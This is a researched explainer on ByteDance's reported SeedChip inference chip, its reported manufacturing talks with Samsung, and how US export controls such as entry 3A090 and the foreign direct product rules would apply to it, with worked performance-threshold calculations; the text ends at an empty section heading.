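# Samsung, ByteDance's SeedChip and US Export Controls

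## How a custom AI chip is made and how US export licensing works

SeedChip is the reported code name of an artificial intelligence chip that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is developing for its own use. On February 11, 2026, Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung Electronics of South Korea to manufacture the chip. ByteDance called the information inaccurate. Although neither company is American, the deal may need permission from the US government because factories that make advanced chips rely on American equipment and software, and Washington claims jurisdiction over much of what they produce. Whether SeedChip needs that permission depends on the type of chip, who handles it on the way to the customer, and where the customer is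 headquartered.

### What an inference chip does

ByteDance, based in Beijing, runs TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. Services like these rely on AI models, which are first trained and then used for inference. Training means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model each time a user types a question. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training takes weeks while inference has to produce a response in seconds, and that companies find it costly to serve the best models as usage grows.

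With its large audience, ByteDance pays that cost every day. The Decoder's *Bytedance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* put the company's planned AI procurement for 2026 at more than 160 billion yuan, about $22 billion, with over half going to chips from the American company Nvidia. A chip built for one job can be cheaper to run than a general-purpose one if it has enough work to do. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude from a survey of the available designs that specialized chips are the better choice where the workload is large and stable. ByteDance also wants a secure supply of chips, a motive Reuters' sources stressed. Nvidia's advanced chips need US licenses to reach China.

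An inference chip needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory because a language model produces an answer in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and uses each piece of data many times, so computing power limits its speed. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far.

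Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A processor with eight stacks of the memory generation introduced in 2023 could read about 10,000 gigabytes a second, since each stack delivers up to 1,254 by Ma and Patterson's figures. One pass through the weights would take 14 milliseconds, so a single user could receive at most about 70 tokens a second. At roughly two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations, which a processor capable of 1,000 trillion operations a second would finish in 0.14 milliseconds. The processor would be idle about 99% of the time while data arrived from memory, so doubling its computing power would barely increase the user's token rate.

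Real services do better than this because they process many users' requests together, so one pass through the weights serves them all. This helps only partly because each user's conversation has its own cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B grows from 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens to 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. *FengHuang* (2025), a study of memory systems for inference, found that the Chinese model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

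Memory capacity is also a constraint. The weights of DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, take up 670 gigabytes, according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on speeding up inference. Eight of the largest memory stacks in the example above hold 384 gigabytes in total, so the model has to be spread over several processors.

The memory in these examples is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of up to 16 stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of the newest generation transfers 1,638 gigabytes a second, compared with 51 for an ordinary server memory module. Cerebras and Groq, two American startups, tried to do without HBM by filling their chips with memory built into the processor itself, which is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Language models became too large for this built-in memory, and both companies later had to add external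 memory.

### From design to delivery

ByteDance is designing SeedChip as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a US think tank, describes as a chip customized for a highly specific workload. Nvidia's graphics processors handle a broader range of calculations. ByteDance is a "fabless" designer, meaning it owns no chip factory, and such designers have to choose a manufacturer early. *How a chip is designed*, an introduction written for people who work on AI governance, says the choice of manufacturer and production process largely determines all the other choices. If US law closed Samsung's factory to ByteDance late in the project, the company would have to redo much of SeedChip's physical layout for another factory's process.

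Design ends with tape-out, when the designer sends the finished files to the manufacturer. A company that manufactures chips for other designers is called a foundry, though US rules use the term "front-end fabricator." The foundry builds the circuits on a round silicon wafer, which can take more than 300 steps according to MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip*. The wafer is then cut into individual dies. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by the research group Epoch AI. Samsung is one of very few alternatives.

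A bare die still needs packaging, which connects it to the circuit board and, in most AI processors, to its memory. KED Global's *Samsung to launch 3D HBM chip packaging service in 2024* describes the usual arrangement, in which the HBM stacks lie next to the processor on a silicon interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them. The foundry can do this work itself or leave it to a packaging company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), which also tests the finished part. The chip is then mounted on a board, the board is installed in a server, and the server is delivered to a data center.

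Epoch AI estimates that, for AI chips produced in 2025, foundries made the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging happened about 8 weeks before. The HBM had to be available by the time packaging began, so a designer with a foundry contract but no memory supplier would have dies it could not package.

Samsung is unusual in being able to supply both chip manufacturing and memory. Its foundry business makes chips for companies that bring their own designs. Its memory business sells HBM, ordinary server memory and flash storage, including to customers who get their processors elsewhere. TSMC makes no HBM. Samsung has tried to use this combination as a selling point. *Samsung vows to offer one-stop AI chip foundry solution* (The Korea Times, 2024) reported its plan for a single service covering fabrication, memory and packaging.

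At a company forum in July 2024, Shim Sang-pil, a vice president of Samsung's foundry business, said that customers were clamoring for HBM and that the foundry had to ask the memory division for more, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Strengthens Turnkey Competitiveness* (2024). HBM has remained scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the bottleneck will last through 2027. Placing a foundry order with Samsung would not by itself guarantee ByteDance a share of that memory, even though Samsung sells both.

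### How a license requirement arises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on most commercial exports, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 732*, one chapter of the EAR, gives the order in which a company should work through the rest. The company mainly needs to know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

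The first question is jurisdiction, because a company has no obligations under the EAR for a product the rules do not cover. With some exceptions, the rules cover American goods anywhere in the world. They also cover a foreign-made product if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content, or if it meets the conditions of a foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. A chip shipped from a Korean factory to a Chinese customer can therefore need a US license even if it never passes through the United States.

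If the EAR apply, the next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a list of control entries, each with a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number, and BIS's *Classify your item* describes finding the right code as key to knowing whether a license is needed. Advanced AI chips belong in entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A processor's performance determines whether it falls in the most powerful class (3A090.a), in a lower one (3A090.b) or outside the entry. HBM has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, so the processor and the memory that Samsung might sell to ByteDance raise separate legal questions. Goods that no entry describes go into a catch-all category, EAR99, and mostly ship without a license.

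Companies may classify their own products or ask BIS for a ruling, but a wrong classification does not remove the need for a license. Classification is difficult for a foundry because it makes chips that other companies design. BIS (2025) acknowledged that a contract can forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. It also saw a risk that a customer could order a die that looks modest, then pay another company to package it into a product above the legal limits.

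The third step is to check the destination. For many goods, the exporter looks up the country on a chart. The rules on advanced chips instead refer to lists of countries in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. South Korea is in the groups of countries that belong to the main international export control arrangements. China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules mention it by name.

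Even when the delivery address is outside China, the exporter has to check where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. BIS (2023) added this test to the chip controls after their first year. If Samsung delivered a controlled AI processor to a ByteDance subsidiary in Norway, a close US ally, the sale would still need a license because the parent company is in Beijing. Separate restrictions apply to particular end uses and to companies on BIS's Entity List, a register of named foreign parties.

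If these checks show that a sale needs a license, the exporter looks for a license exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. If none applies, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a license. How close this requirement comes to a ban depends on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of sale. An applicant can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Two sales of the same chip can fall under different policies, depending on where the chip ships from and who is buying it.

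### The sequence of rules

BIS issued the first of its current controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023. It added controls on HBM in December 2024 and new rules for foundries and packaging companies in January 2025. In January 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews some license applications for sales to China. These five measures were in place when Reuters reported the Samsung talks that February. A sixth measure, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and changed the foundry rules again.

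## What was reported about SeedChip and Samsung, and what has followed

Almost all public information about SeedChip and Samsung comes from one article, the Reuters exclusive of February 11, 2026. Other outlets quickly repeated it, including South Korea's Asia Business Daily, in *China's ByteDance Developing In‑House AI Chip, In Talks with Samsung Electronics*, and TechNode, which covers Chinese technology. Neither had a source of its own, so the number of outlets that ran the story adds no evidence for it.

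### What Reuters' sources said

Mo and colleagues relied on four unnamed people. Three described the chip project and ByteDance's budget. The fourth described only a staff meeting in January, at which Zhao Qi, the executive in charge of the Doubao chatbot, conceded that the company's AI models trailed those of leaders such as OpenAI. Some claims had more support than others:

| Claim | People behind it |
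|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks with Samsung to manufacture it | Two |
| ByteDance aims to receive sample chips by the end of March 2026 | The same two |
| It plans to produce at least 100,000 units in 2026 | One of those two and a third person |
| It wants to raise production gradually to as many as 350,000 units | One |
| The talks include access to scarce memory chips | One |
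| It plans to spend over 160 billion yuan on AI procurement in 2026 | One |

Reuters did not say whether the last three claims came from the same person. It also gave no source for the name SeedChip, though the name is plausible because ByteDance founded a unit called Seed in 2023 to develop AI models.

The first two claims have the firmest sourcing, but the timetable is hard to reconcile with talks that were still going on. On February 11, the end of March was less than seven weeks away, while Epoch AI puts the time from logic die to shipment at 16 weeks. A foundry can hurry a small test batch, but the wafers for these samples had probably entered production before the article appeared. Samsung may have been making test chips while the two companies negotiated a larger order. The samples could also have been coming from another factory, because Reuters did not name their supplier. Shaik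 (2026) wrote a day later, in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, that Samsung would provide them.

The production figures are ByteDance's plans, and no source said that Samsung had agreed to them. Reuters gave no date for the 350,000 figure. TweakTown's *TikTok parent company ByteDance to have 2 custom AI chips* put ByteDance's 2024 purchases of the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at more than 200,000. SeedChip's first-year target was about half that number, although this comparison doesn't account for how much work each chip can do.

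Reuters' source said ByteDance would spend more than half of the 160 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and its own chip combined, but the article did not give separate amounts, so the budget figure reveals little about SeedChip. According to Quartz (2026), Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that ByteDance had raised its AI infrastructure budget by 25% to 200 billion yuan, which implies an earlier budget of 160 billion. This gives the total some support, but Bloomberg may have taken the earlier figure from Reuters, so it may not be independent confirmation.

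### Which memory chips

Reuters referred to "memory chip supplies" and did not mention HBM. The phrase could also cover ordinary server memory or flash storage. One source said the memory shortage made the deal particularly attractive.

Later accounts added references to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Shaik, writing on the Samsung news site SamMobile, attributed the shortage to demand for HBM3 and HBM4, two generations of the technology. TechRound gave a similar explanation, partly credited to SamMobile, directly after summarizing the negotiations. A summary on the news site Particle, *ByteDance in Samsung Talks for 'SeedChip' AI Processor as Company Disputes Report*, went further, listing access to HBM as a reported subject of the talks. The Asia Business Daily and TechNode kept to Reuters' broader wording.

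HBM is a reasonable guess for an AI processor's memory, but it is only a guess, and whether it is correct matters because the US controls HBM separately.

Farooqui (2026), also on SamMobile, relayed speculation from South Korea that ByteDance wanted Samsung's foundry only as a way to secure memory. Reuters' source had made a weaker claim, that the memory was an attraction of the deal.

### What ByteDance denied

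A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters that the information about the company's in-house chip project was inaccurate, but did not elaborate. Samsung declined to comment.

ByteDance could have meant that it was developing no such chip, that it was not negotiating with Samsung, or only that some of the dates and quantities were wrong. As Reuters paraphrased the statement, ByteDance disputed information about a chip project without disputing that the project exists. The Decoder's reading of the statement as a denial of the project itself is therefore probably too broad.

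A blanket denial would also conflict with other evidence that ByteDance designs chips. In September 2025, Potkin and Mo, two of the three reporters on the SeedChip story, found that the company was advertising six chip-related jobs, including one on its AI chip team. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr later reported that ByteDance had more than 1,000 chip research and development staff, according to Chen's *ByteDance expands chip team to 1,000, advancing four major design lines*.

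The denial casts more doubt on Samsung's part in the story, since nobody outside Reuters' group of sources has confirmed it. In June 2026, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* repeated that ByteDance was developing an inference chip. It did not mention Samsung, though it gave the chip only half a sentence.

### The earlier plan with Broadcom and TSMC

ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest in 2022. The first detailed report of an advanced AI processor came two years later. In *China's ByteDance working with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip, sources say*, Baptista (2024) cited two people who said ByteDance was working on the processor with Broadcom, an American chip designer. TSMC would manufacture it on a 5-nanometer process, and the design would comply with US export restrictions. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology,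 or process node, in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer generations that fit more circuitry into the same area. According to the Reuters text in The Edge Malaysia, no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced a joint chip at that level since Washington introduced its controls in 2022.

Other reporting made the plan look less settled. Fortune (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that the two companies had reached no deal on the 5-nanometer chip. Broadcom was already supplying an older 7-nanometer AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. TSMC was unlikely to start manufacturing the new chip in 2024, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Reuters report.

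The Information, a technology news site, then reported that ByteDance had designed two chips and wanted TSMC to mass-produce them by 2026. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. According to TweakTown's account of that report, one chip was for training and the other for inference.

Potkin and Mo reported that TSMC was still not making chips for ByteDance by September 2025. They also reported that ByteDance's chip designers, many of whom worked in Beijing or Shanghai, had just learned that they belonged to a Singapore unit. Some found out when they were added to a new group on the company's messaging platform. The reporters thought the arrangement might help ByteDance obtain advanced chip technology, because since late 2023 US rules had kept mainland Chinese companies from using TSMC for AI chips above certain performance thresholds. However, the headquarters test would still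 cover a Singapore unit with a parent in Beijing.

SeedChip could be a continuation of this work. The inference chip in The Information's report had the same purpose and target year as SeedChip, and Shaik assumed that ByteDance had moved the Broadcom design from TSMC to Samsung. Mo and colleagues mentioned the Broadcom project only as background and did not identify it with SeedChip. Moving the design to Samsung would have required redoing much of the physical layout. It is unclear from the available reporting whether Samsung was negotiating over an adapted version of the old chip or a different one.

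It is also unclear whether SeedChip would be ByteDance's first AI chip. Mo and colleagues wrote that the company had yet to launch a chip of its own, while its rival Alibaba had unveiled its Zhenwu processor in January 2026 and another rival, Baidu, was selling chips to outside customers. But five months before that article, Potkin and Mo had written that the chips ByteDance had released could handle only inference. Perhaps the earlier article included chips in internal use and the later one referred to a public launch. The phrase "its own chip" is also ambiguous because ByteDance develops video decoding and networking chips as well.

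### ByteDance's other chips

ByteDance is separately developing a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a server's software and coordinates its work. AI processors handle the large calculations inside a model, so a CPU would work alongside SeedChip. Mo and Potkin reported the CPU project on May 28, 2026, citing three people. ByteDance was pursuing two versions, one based on technology from the British company Arm and the other on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor executes. It had approached outside partners for help designing the CPU and securing foundry capacity.

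The motive was partly cost. Two of the sources said Intel and AMD, which supply ByteDance's CPUs, had raised prices by 10% to 35% from one quarter to the next. ByteDance also expects to need more CPUs for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

A month later, Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that ByteDance wanted to finish the design by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year. One source said the company had been using an early version internally since late 2025, whereas a source for Mo and Potkin had called the project early-stage. Both accounts can be true if Mo and Potkin's source was describing the new generation.

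Around the same time, The Information reported that ByteDance was working on another inference chip, similar in structure to Groq's processors. Three people said ByteDance was working with InnoStar, a Chinese memory startup, to build InnoStar's technology into the chip. Picoheart, a ByteDance company in Singapore, had bought 9.5% of InnoStar in 2024, according to Potkin and Mo. The Information presented this as a new chip and reported on it about two months after SeedChip samples were due, but the two can be confused because both run AI models.

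Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* treated the CPU and the Groq-like chip as one project. It also described SeedChip as a TSMC chip dating from 2024 that would enter mass production in 2026, and didn't mention the reported talks with Samsung. A reader relying on that article could mistake a delay or an advance in any of these projects for news about SeedChip.

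### Where SeedChip stood in December 2026

By the end of March, there was no report that samples had arrived. Searches of English and Korean news up to December 2026 also found no report of a signed contract with Samsung, a process node for SeedChip or a performance figure. Searches in Chinese found no articles on the subject, so a Chinese report could have gone unnoticed. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the project failed because, as Chen noted in the South China Morning Post, ByteDance has never publicly disclosed its progress on chips.

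Some pages claim more. The market-news site Rallies headlined its summary *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba*, although its opening sentence described the companies as still in talks. Rallies also said SeedChip had a 5-nanometer design. That detail is not in Reuters' February article, but it matches the 2024 TSMC plan. Shaik mentioned Samsung's newer 2-nanometer process when discussing ByteDance's interest but cited nobody who said SeedChip would use it.

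The most suggestive later report concerns Qualcomm, an American company best known for smartphone chips. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance would buy millions of custom chips from Qualcomm, and that Qualcomm would help turn a finished ByteDance design into a product ready for manufacture. Reuters wrote in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not verify this. A month later, Reuters' own sources said the two companies were still in talks and the outcome was uncertain.

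The finished design Bloomberg reported could have been SeedChip. It was probably not the next-generation CPU, which ByteDance did not expect to complete until early 2027. But it could have been another chip, since ByteDance has others in development and one of Reuters' sources said the talks with Qualcomm concerned video processing units. If the design was SeedChip, it still needed work in late May before mass production could begin, which would make 100,000 units by the end of the year a very ambitious target. It would also be unclear why ByteDance needed Qualcomm if it had already made arrangements with Samsung.

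ByteDance has kept looking for other suppliers. In October it was in advanced talks to buy custom data-center chips from Taiwan's MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). A company short of processors might hold such talks whether or not its own chip was on schedule, so they are weak evidence of SeedChip's progress.

The performance figure is the most important missing detail for US export law, because without it nobody outside the project can tell whether entry 3A090 covers SeedChip. Reuters' sources said in 2024 that the Broadcom design would comply with US restrictions, but the February 2026 article contains no such assurance about SeedChip.

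## When a chip made in South Korea needs a US license

Whether US law applies to SeedChip depends on the chip's performance, which has not been published. The rule that extends US export controls to Korean factories covers only certain classes of product, and the relevant class for AI processors is entry 3A090. If SeedChip is powerful enough to fall under that entry, Samsung needs a license to deliver it to ByteDance anywhere outside the United States; otherwise the rule doesn't apply.

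### How US law reaches a Samsung factory

The advanced computing foreign direct product rule is paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. It has one condition about how a factory makes a product and another about where it is going.

A chip can meet the first condition in two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. Or it may come from a factory, or a "major component" of a factory, that is the direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, lists 27 control entries that count, covering electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security.

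The second way is much easier to meet. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment, so a single machine is enough. For example, Samsung might etch SeedChip's wafers with a machine from Lam Research, a Californian toolmaker. Lam used listed US technology to produce the machine, and etching is essential to making advanced chips, so every die from that line would meet the condition if it also falls within 3A090. This holds whether Lam built the machine in the United States or abroad. A Dutch or Japanese company's machine could also qualify if the company used listed US technology or software to produce it.

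In theory, Samsung could show that no such machine had touched a particular wafer. But according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, BIS added a "red flag," or official warning sign, to the EAR in December 2024. Under it, companies should presume that the maker of any integrated circuit used at least one qualifying US tool. BIS introduced the red flag alongside controls on chipmaking equipment, but the definition of a major component is the same. An exporter has to resolve a red flag before shipping, even though it isn't proof. To do that, Samsung would need a production line without American etching, deposition, inspection or test tools, and no chipmaker is known to run one at the leading edge.

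The rule can also apply to ByteDance's design work. It covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing a wafer, a die or a mask (the stencil that carries the circuit pattern). If ByteDance used listed US software to create the design files for a 3A090 chip, the files can fall under the EAR. US law could then apply both when ByteDance sends the files to Korea and when Samsung delivers the chips.

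### Why delivery outside China does not help

The destination condition has broadened over time. At the end of 2024, the rule covered chips going to countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security concern), D:4 (missile-technology concern) and D:5, except close US partners. It also covered chips going anywhere to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

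Cleary Gottlieb explains that BIS made the destination scope worldwide in January 2025. That change came with the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing plan for AI chips that BIS stopped enforcing four months later. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the plan but kept the worldwide scope. A 3A090 chip from Samsung's factory therefore fell under the EAR wherever it was going, both when Reuters reported the talks and after the November rule.

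A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license for every sale. Samsung needs a license to ship a 3A090 chip to China because of the destination, and to ship one to ByteDance elsewhere because of the headquarters test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this test to November 17, 2023, when it began to apply to both 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test was still in force.

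Samsung would therefore need a license even if it invoiced ByteDance's Singapore unit and sent the chips to a data center there, without their ever entering China. It would also need one to hand over the chips in South Korea, because the controls cover transfers within a country.

The foreign direct product rule counts a company's involvement in any role, so ByteDance could not avoid it simply by buying from Samsung through a distributor. BIS's examples of these roles are the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (a party that receives the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee and the end user. The seller must have "knowledge" of the relevant facts, which includes having reason to know them. Samsung would struggle to claim it lacked that knowledge about a chip ByteDance had designed for its own use.

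Delivery to Singapore has also needed a license under a separate rule since November 19, 2026, when BIS began requiring one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US can avoid this requirement by meeting reporting conditions, but ByteDance cannot.

### The performance thresholds

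Once the seller and destination are clear, whether the chip needs a license depends on two measures in 3A090, which BIS republished in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS mentions no change to either measure or to the thresholds in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

The first measure is total processing performance (TPP):

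**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. TPP is therefore the speed on an ordinary datasheet multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If the inputs have different lengths, the formula uses the longer one.

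A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation adds together the performance of all the processing units on the chip and ignores speed gains from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros.

The second measure relates that performance to the amount of silicon:

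**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

The area is measured in square millimeters and includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A density limit covers small, efficient processors that a buyer could install in large numbers to make up for each one's modest speed.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
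| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Meeting either row for a class is enough. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 stays outside both classes, however dense it is.

Both classes also exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, including many chips for personal computers and other devices. Even if ByteDance never markets SeedChip, a chip designed to run its AI services on servers would still count as designed for data centers.

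Data-center chips in the lower class, 3A090.b, are eligible for License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), but those in 3A090.a are not. Under NAC, an exporter notifies BIS before shipping and may proceed without a license unless BIS requires one.

### Where Nvidia's H20 falls

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023. According to its published specifications, the chip performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. At 16 bits it performs 148 trillion, which gives the same TPP.

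The H20 uses the same die as Nvidia's much faster H100, with part of the circuitry disabled. Nvidia gives the die's area as 814 square millimeters, so the H20's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 can also fall within 3A090.b if its density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is lower. The H20 therefore falls outside both classes.

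The large die lowers the density because the disabled circuits still count as area. If Nvidia had achieved the same TPP on a 700-square-millimeter die, the density would have been 3.38 and the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b.

### Why the thresholds affect training more than inference

Neither formula includes memory, so Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's while giving it faster memory (4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350). The faster memory makes the H20 better than the H100 for part of inference.

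If the weights of Llama 3 70B are instead stored at 8 bits each, they occupy 70 gigabytes. In the decode phase, when the model writes its answer token by token, the chip must read all the weights for each token, which takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100. A single user could therefore get at most about 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100, ignoring the time needed to read the user's cache. The H20 is faster here even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

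But the H100 is faster in prefill, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once. A 4,000-token prompt requires about 560 trillion operations, which take 1.9 seconds at the H20's peak speed and 0.3 seconds at the H100's.

In training, as in prefill, the chip handles many tokens together and uses each weight repeatedly, so speed depends mainly on arithmetic, which TPP measures. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token, because the system has to work out how to adjust the weights. A company would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and it would have to keep them all exchanging data during the training run.

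The thresholds still affect inference. A service as large as Doubao processes many conversations together, and each additional user adds about 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic per token on an H20. At around 37 simultaneous users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and each further user slows the response for everyone. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 users. Long conversations have larger caches, so reading memory takes up a larger share of the time. A SeedChip below the thresholds could therefore handle long conversations well but still be an expensive way to serve very large numbers of short ones.

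### The bandwidth limits that BIS set by letter

In April 2025 the US government addressed this gap without changing 3A090. The EAR allow BIS to impose a license requirement on an individual company by sending it what exporters call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that month that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, other D:5 countries, or companies headquartered in any of them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two.

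Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Its American rival AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 processor and expected charges of up to $800 million. That July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20, but the company still had to apply for them.

Neither company's filing gave numerical limits. The Financial Times reported figures from a message that Intel had sent to its Chinese customers. By that account, a chip needed a license if it met any one of these conditions:

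- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a combined total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more

Later reporting on Nvidia supports the first figure. In August 2025 Reuters described a new Nvidia chip for China, the RTX6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. Nvidia would have had little reason to choose that speed unless it faced the same limit as Intel. The H20's bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes per second, is almost three times that limit.

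A limit on memory speed directly affects inference. At 1,400 gigabytes per second, reading Llama's 70 gigabytes of weights once takes 50 milliseconds, so one chip can generate at most 20 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 on the H20.

These letters do not bind Samsung, because an individual notice binds only the company that receives it. BIS would have to amend the EAR to impose the same limits on everyone. There is no public report that Samsung received a letter with bandwidth limits, but it could have received one without the public knowing. BIS doesn't normally publish such letters, and the ones to Nvidia and AMD became known because both companies had to inform their investors.

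BIS could also impose a license requirement on Samsung by letter at any time. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nanometers or below to Chinese customers. So a deal that was lawful when ByteDance and Samsung signed it could need a license by the time the chips were ready.

BIS would still need jurisdiction over a chip that fell outside 3A090. One possible basis is the separate foreign direct product rule for supercomputers. BIS says this rule covers any item made with the listed US technology or equipment, whatever its performance, if the seller knows that it is for a supercomputer in China. The government told Nvidia that it was restricting the H20 because of the risk that the chip would be used in such a supercomputer.

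The supercomputer rule could apply to SeedChip even without a letter, if Samsung knew that ByteDance would install the chips in a large enough system. The EAR's definition of a supercomputer makes this less likely, because it is based on computing power at 32 or 64 bits within a certain volume, and inference chips mostly compute at 16 bits or fewer.

### How powerful SeedChip could be

The highest TPP that SeedChip could have without entering 3A090 depends on how much silicon ByteDance is willing to pay for. These limits follow from the thresholds:

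| Total area of logic dies (mm²) | TPP must stay below | Equivalent speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or less | 1,600 | 200 |
| 600 | 1,920 | 240 |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 400 |
| 3,000 or more | 4,800 | 600 |

Standard lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters. A SeedChip with one die would therefore have to stay below a TPP of 2,400, roughly the arithmetic throughput of an H20. Doubling that throughput would take at least four very large dies in one package. Such a chip is possible, but ByteDance would be paying for a lot of silicon with little computing power for its area.

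A newer manufacturing process would not raise these ceilings. Samsung's 2-nanometer process would fit the same arithmetic circuits into a smaller die, which would have a higher performance density. ByteDance could still benefit from lower power consumption, and it could fill the saved space with built-in memory, which counts toward the die area and is useful for inference.

The table covers only computing power. The 3A090 thresholds for processors would let ByteDance pair any of these designs with memory as fast as the H20's, but its choice of memory would be much narrower if BIS sent Samsung the limits that Intel reported. One stack of the high-bandwidth memory introduced in 2023 delivers up to 1,254 gigabytes per second, which would leave less than 446 gigabytes per second for connections to other chips. Two such stacks at full speed, or one stack of the newest generation, would exceed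 the memory limit.

The most capable single-die SeedChip outside 3A090 would therefore compute about as fast as an H20 and, unless BIS intervened by letter, have memory at least as fast. ByteDance's large purchases of H20s suggest that it has a use for chips like this. But Samsung could not rely on ByteDance's own performance figures to ship one, because US rules require a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a.

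## How the foundry rule presumes a chip is restricted

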